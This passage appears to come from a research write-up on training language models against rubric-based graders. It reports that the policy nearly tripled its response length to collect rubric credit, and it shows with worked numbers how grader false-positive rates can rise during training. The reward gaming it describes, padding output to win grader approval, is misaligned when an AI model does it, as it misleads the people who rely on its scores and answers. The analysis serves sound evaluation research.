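Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, because 90% of their weight rewards a response for containing something and only 9% concerns errors or unwanted content. The policy satisfied 42.5% of the criteria that reward content, up from 27.6%, but its share for those on errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even a perfect grader would have rewarded much of the added text. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, medical responses became 4.1 times as long, so grader errors may have contributed to the growth, but the experiment can't show how much.

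The panel's preference without a rubric depends partly on its instructions, which included conciseness among the five qualities to rate and called for lower ratings for long lists that contain several errors. Human readers might object less to the length, but none compared the two policies. On HealthBench, whose rubrics penalise more faults, responses became only 1.7 times as long and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This is consistent with the explanation that the training rubrics had too few criteria against errors and padding, though changing those criteria and retraining would be a better test.

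### Why accuracy before training can overstate accuracy during it

Developers usually test a grader on responses collected before training, which can mislead them about its error rate later in training. In the background-paragraph example, suppose 2% of the untrained policy's responses contain such a paragraph. The overall false positive rate is then 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 12%, which looks ordinary. If training raises the share with a paragraph to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 82% and the factor 1 − a − b falls from 0.69 to 0.07, although the grader hasn't changed.

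Correcting the pass rate with the old error rates doesn't help. Suppose the share of responses that truly meet the criterion stays at 30%, and the paragraph has spread to 30% of all responses. The grader accepts 49%, and the correction raises this to 54%, even further from the true 30%.

A grader's mistakes can also account for much of the reward in training before any feature spreads. Suppose 10% of responses meet a criterion, and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't (a = 0.1) and wrongly rejects 20% of those that do (b = 0.2). It then accepts 8% of all responses correctly and 9% wrongly, so more than half of the rewards on that criterion are undeserved, even though the grader's overall accuracy is 89%.

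Measurements of this change during training are still rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, though that comparison didn't involve training. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of a run. In the paragraph example, about 55 unmet criteria from each point would usually be enough to detect the rise in false positives from 12% to 34%.

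Mahmoud and colleagues checked their reference panel against human experts on answers by GPT-4 models, but not on the long responses their policies wrote late in training. If those responses also mislead the panel, the true error rates are higher than the reported ones.
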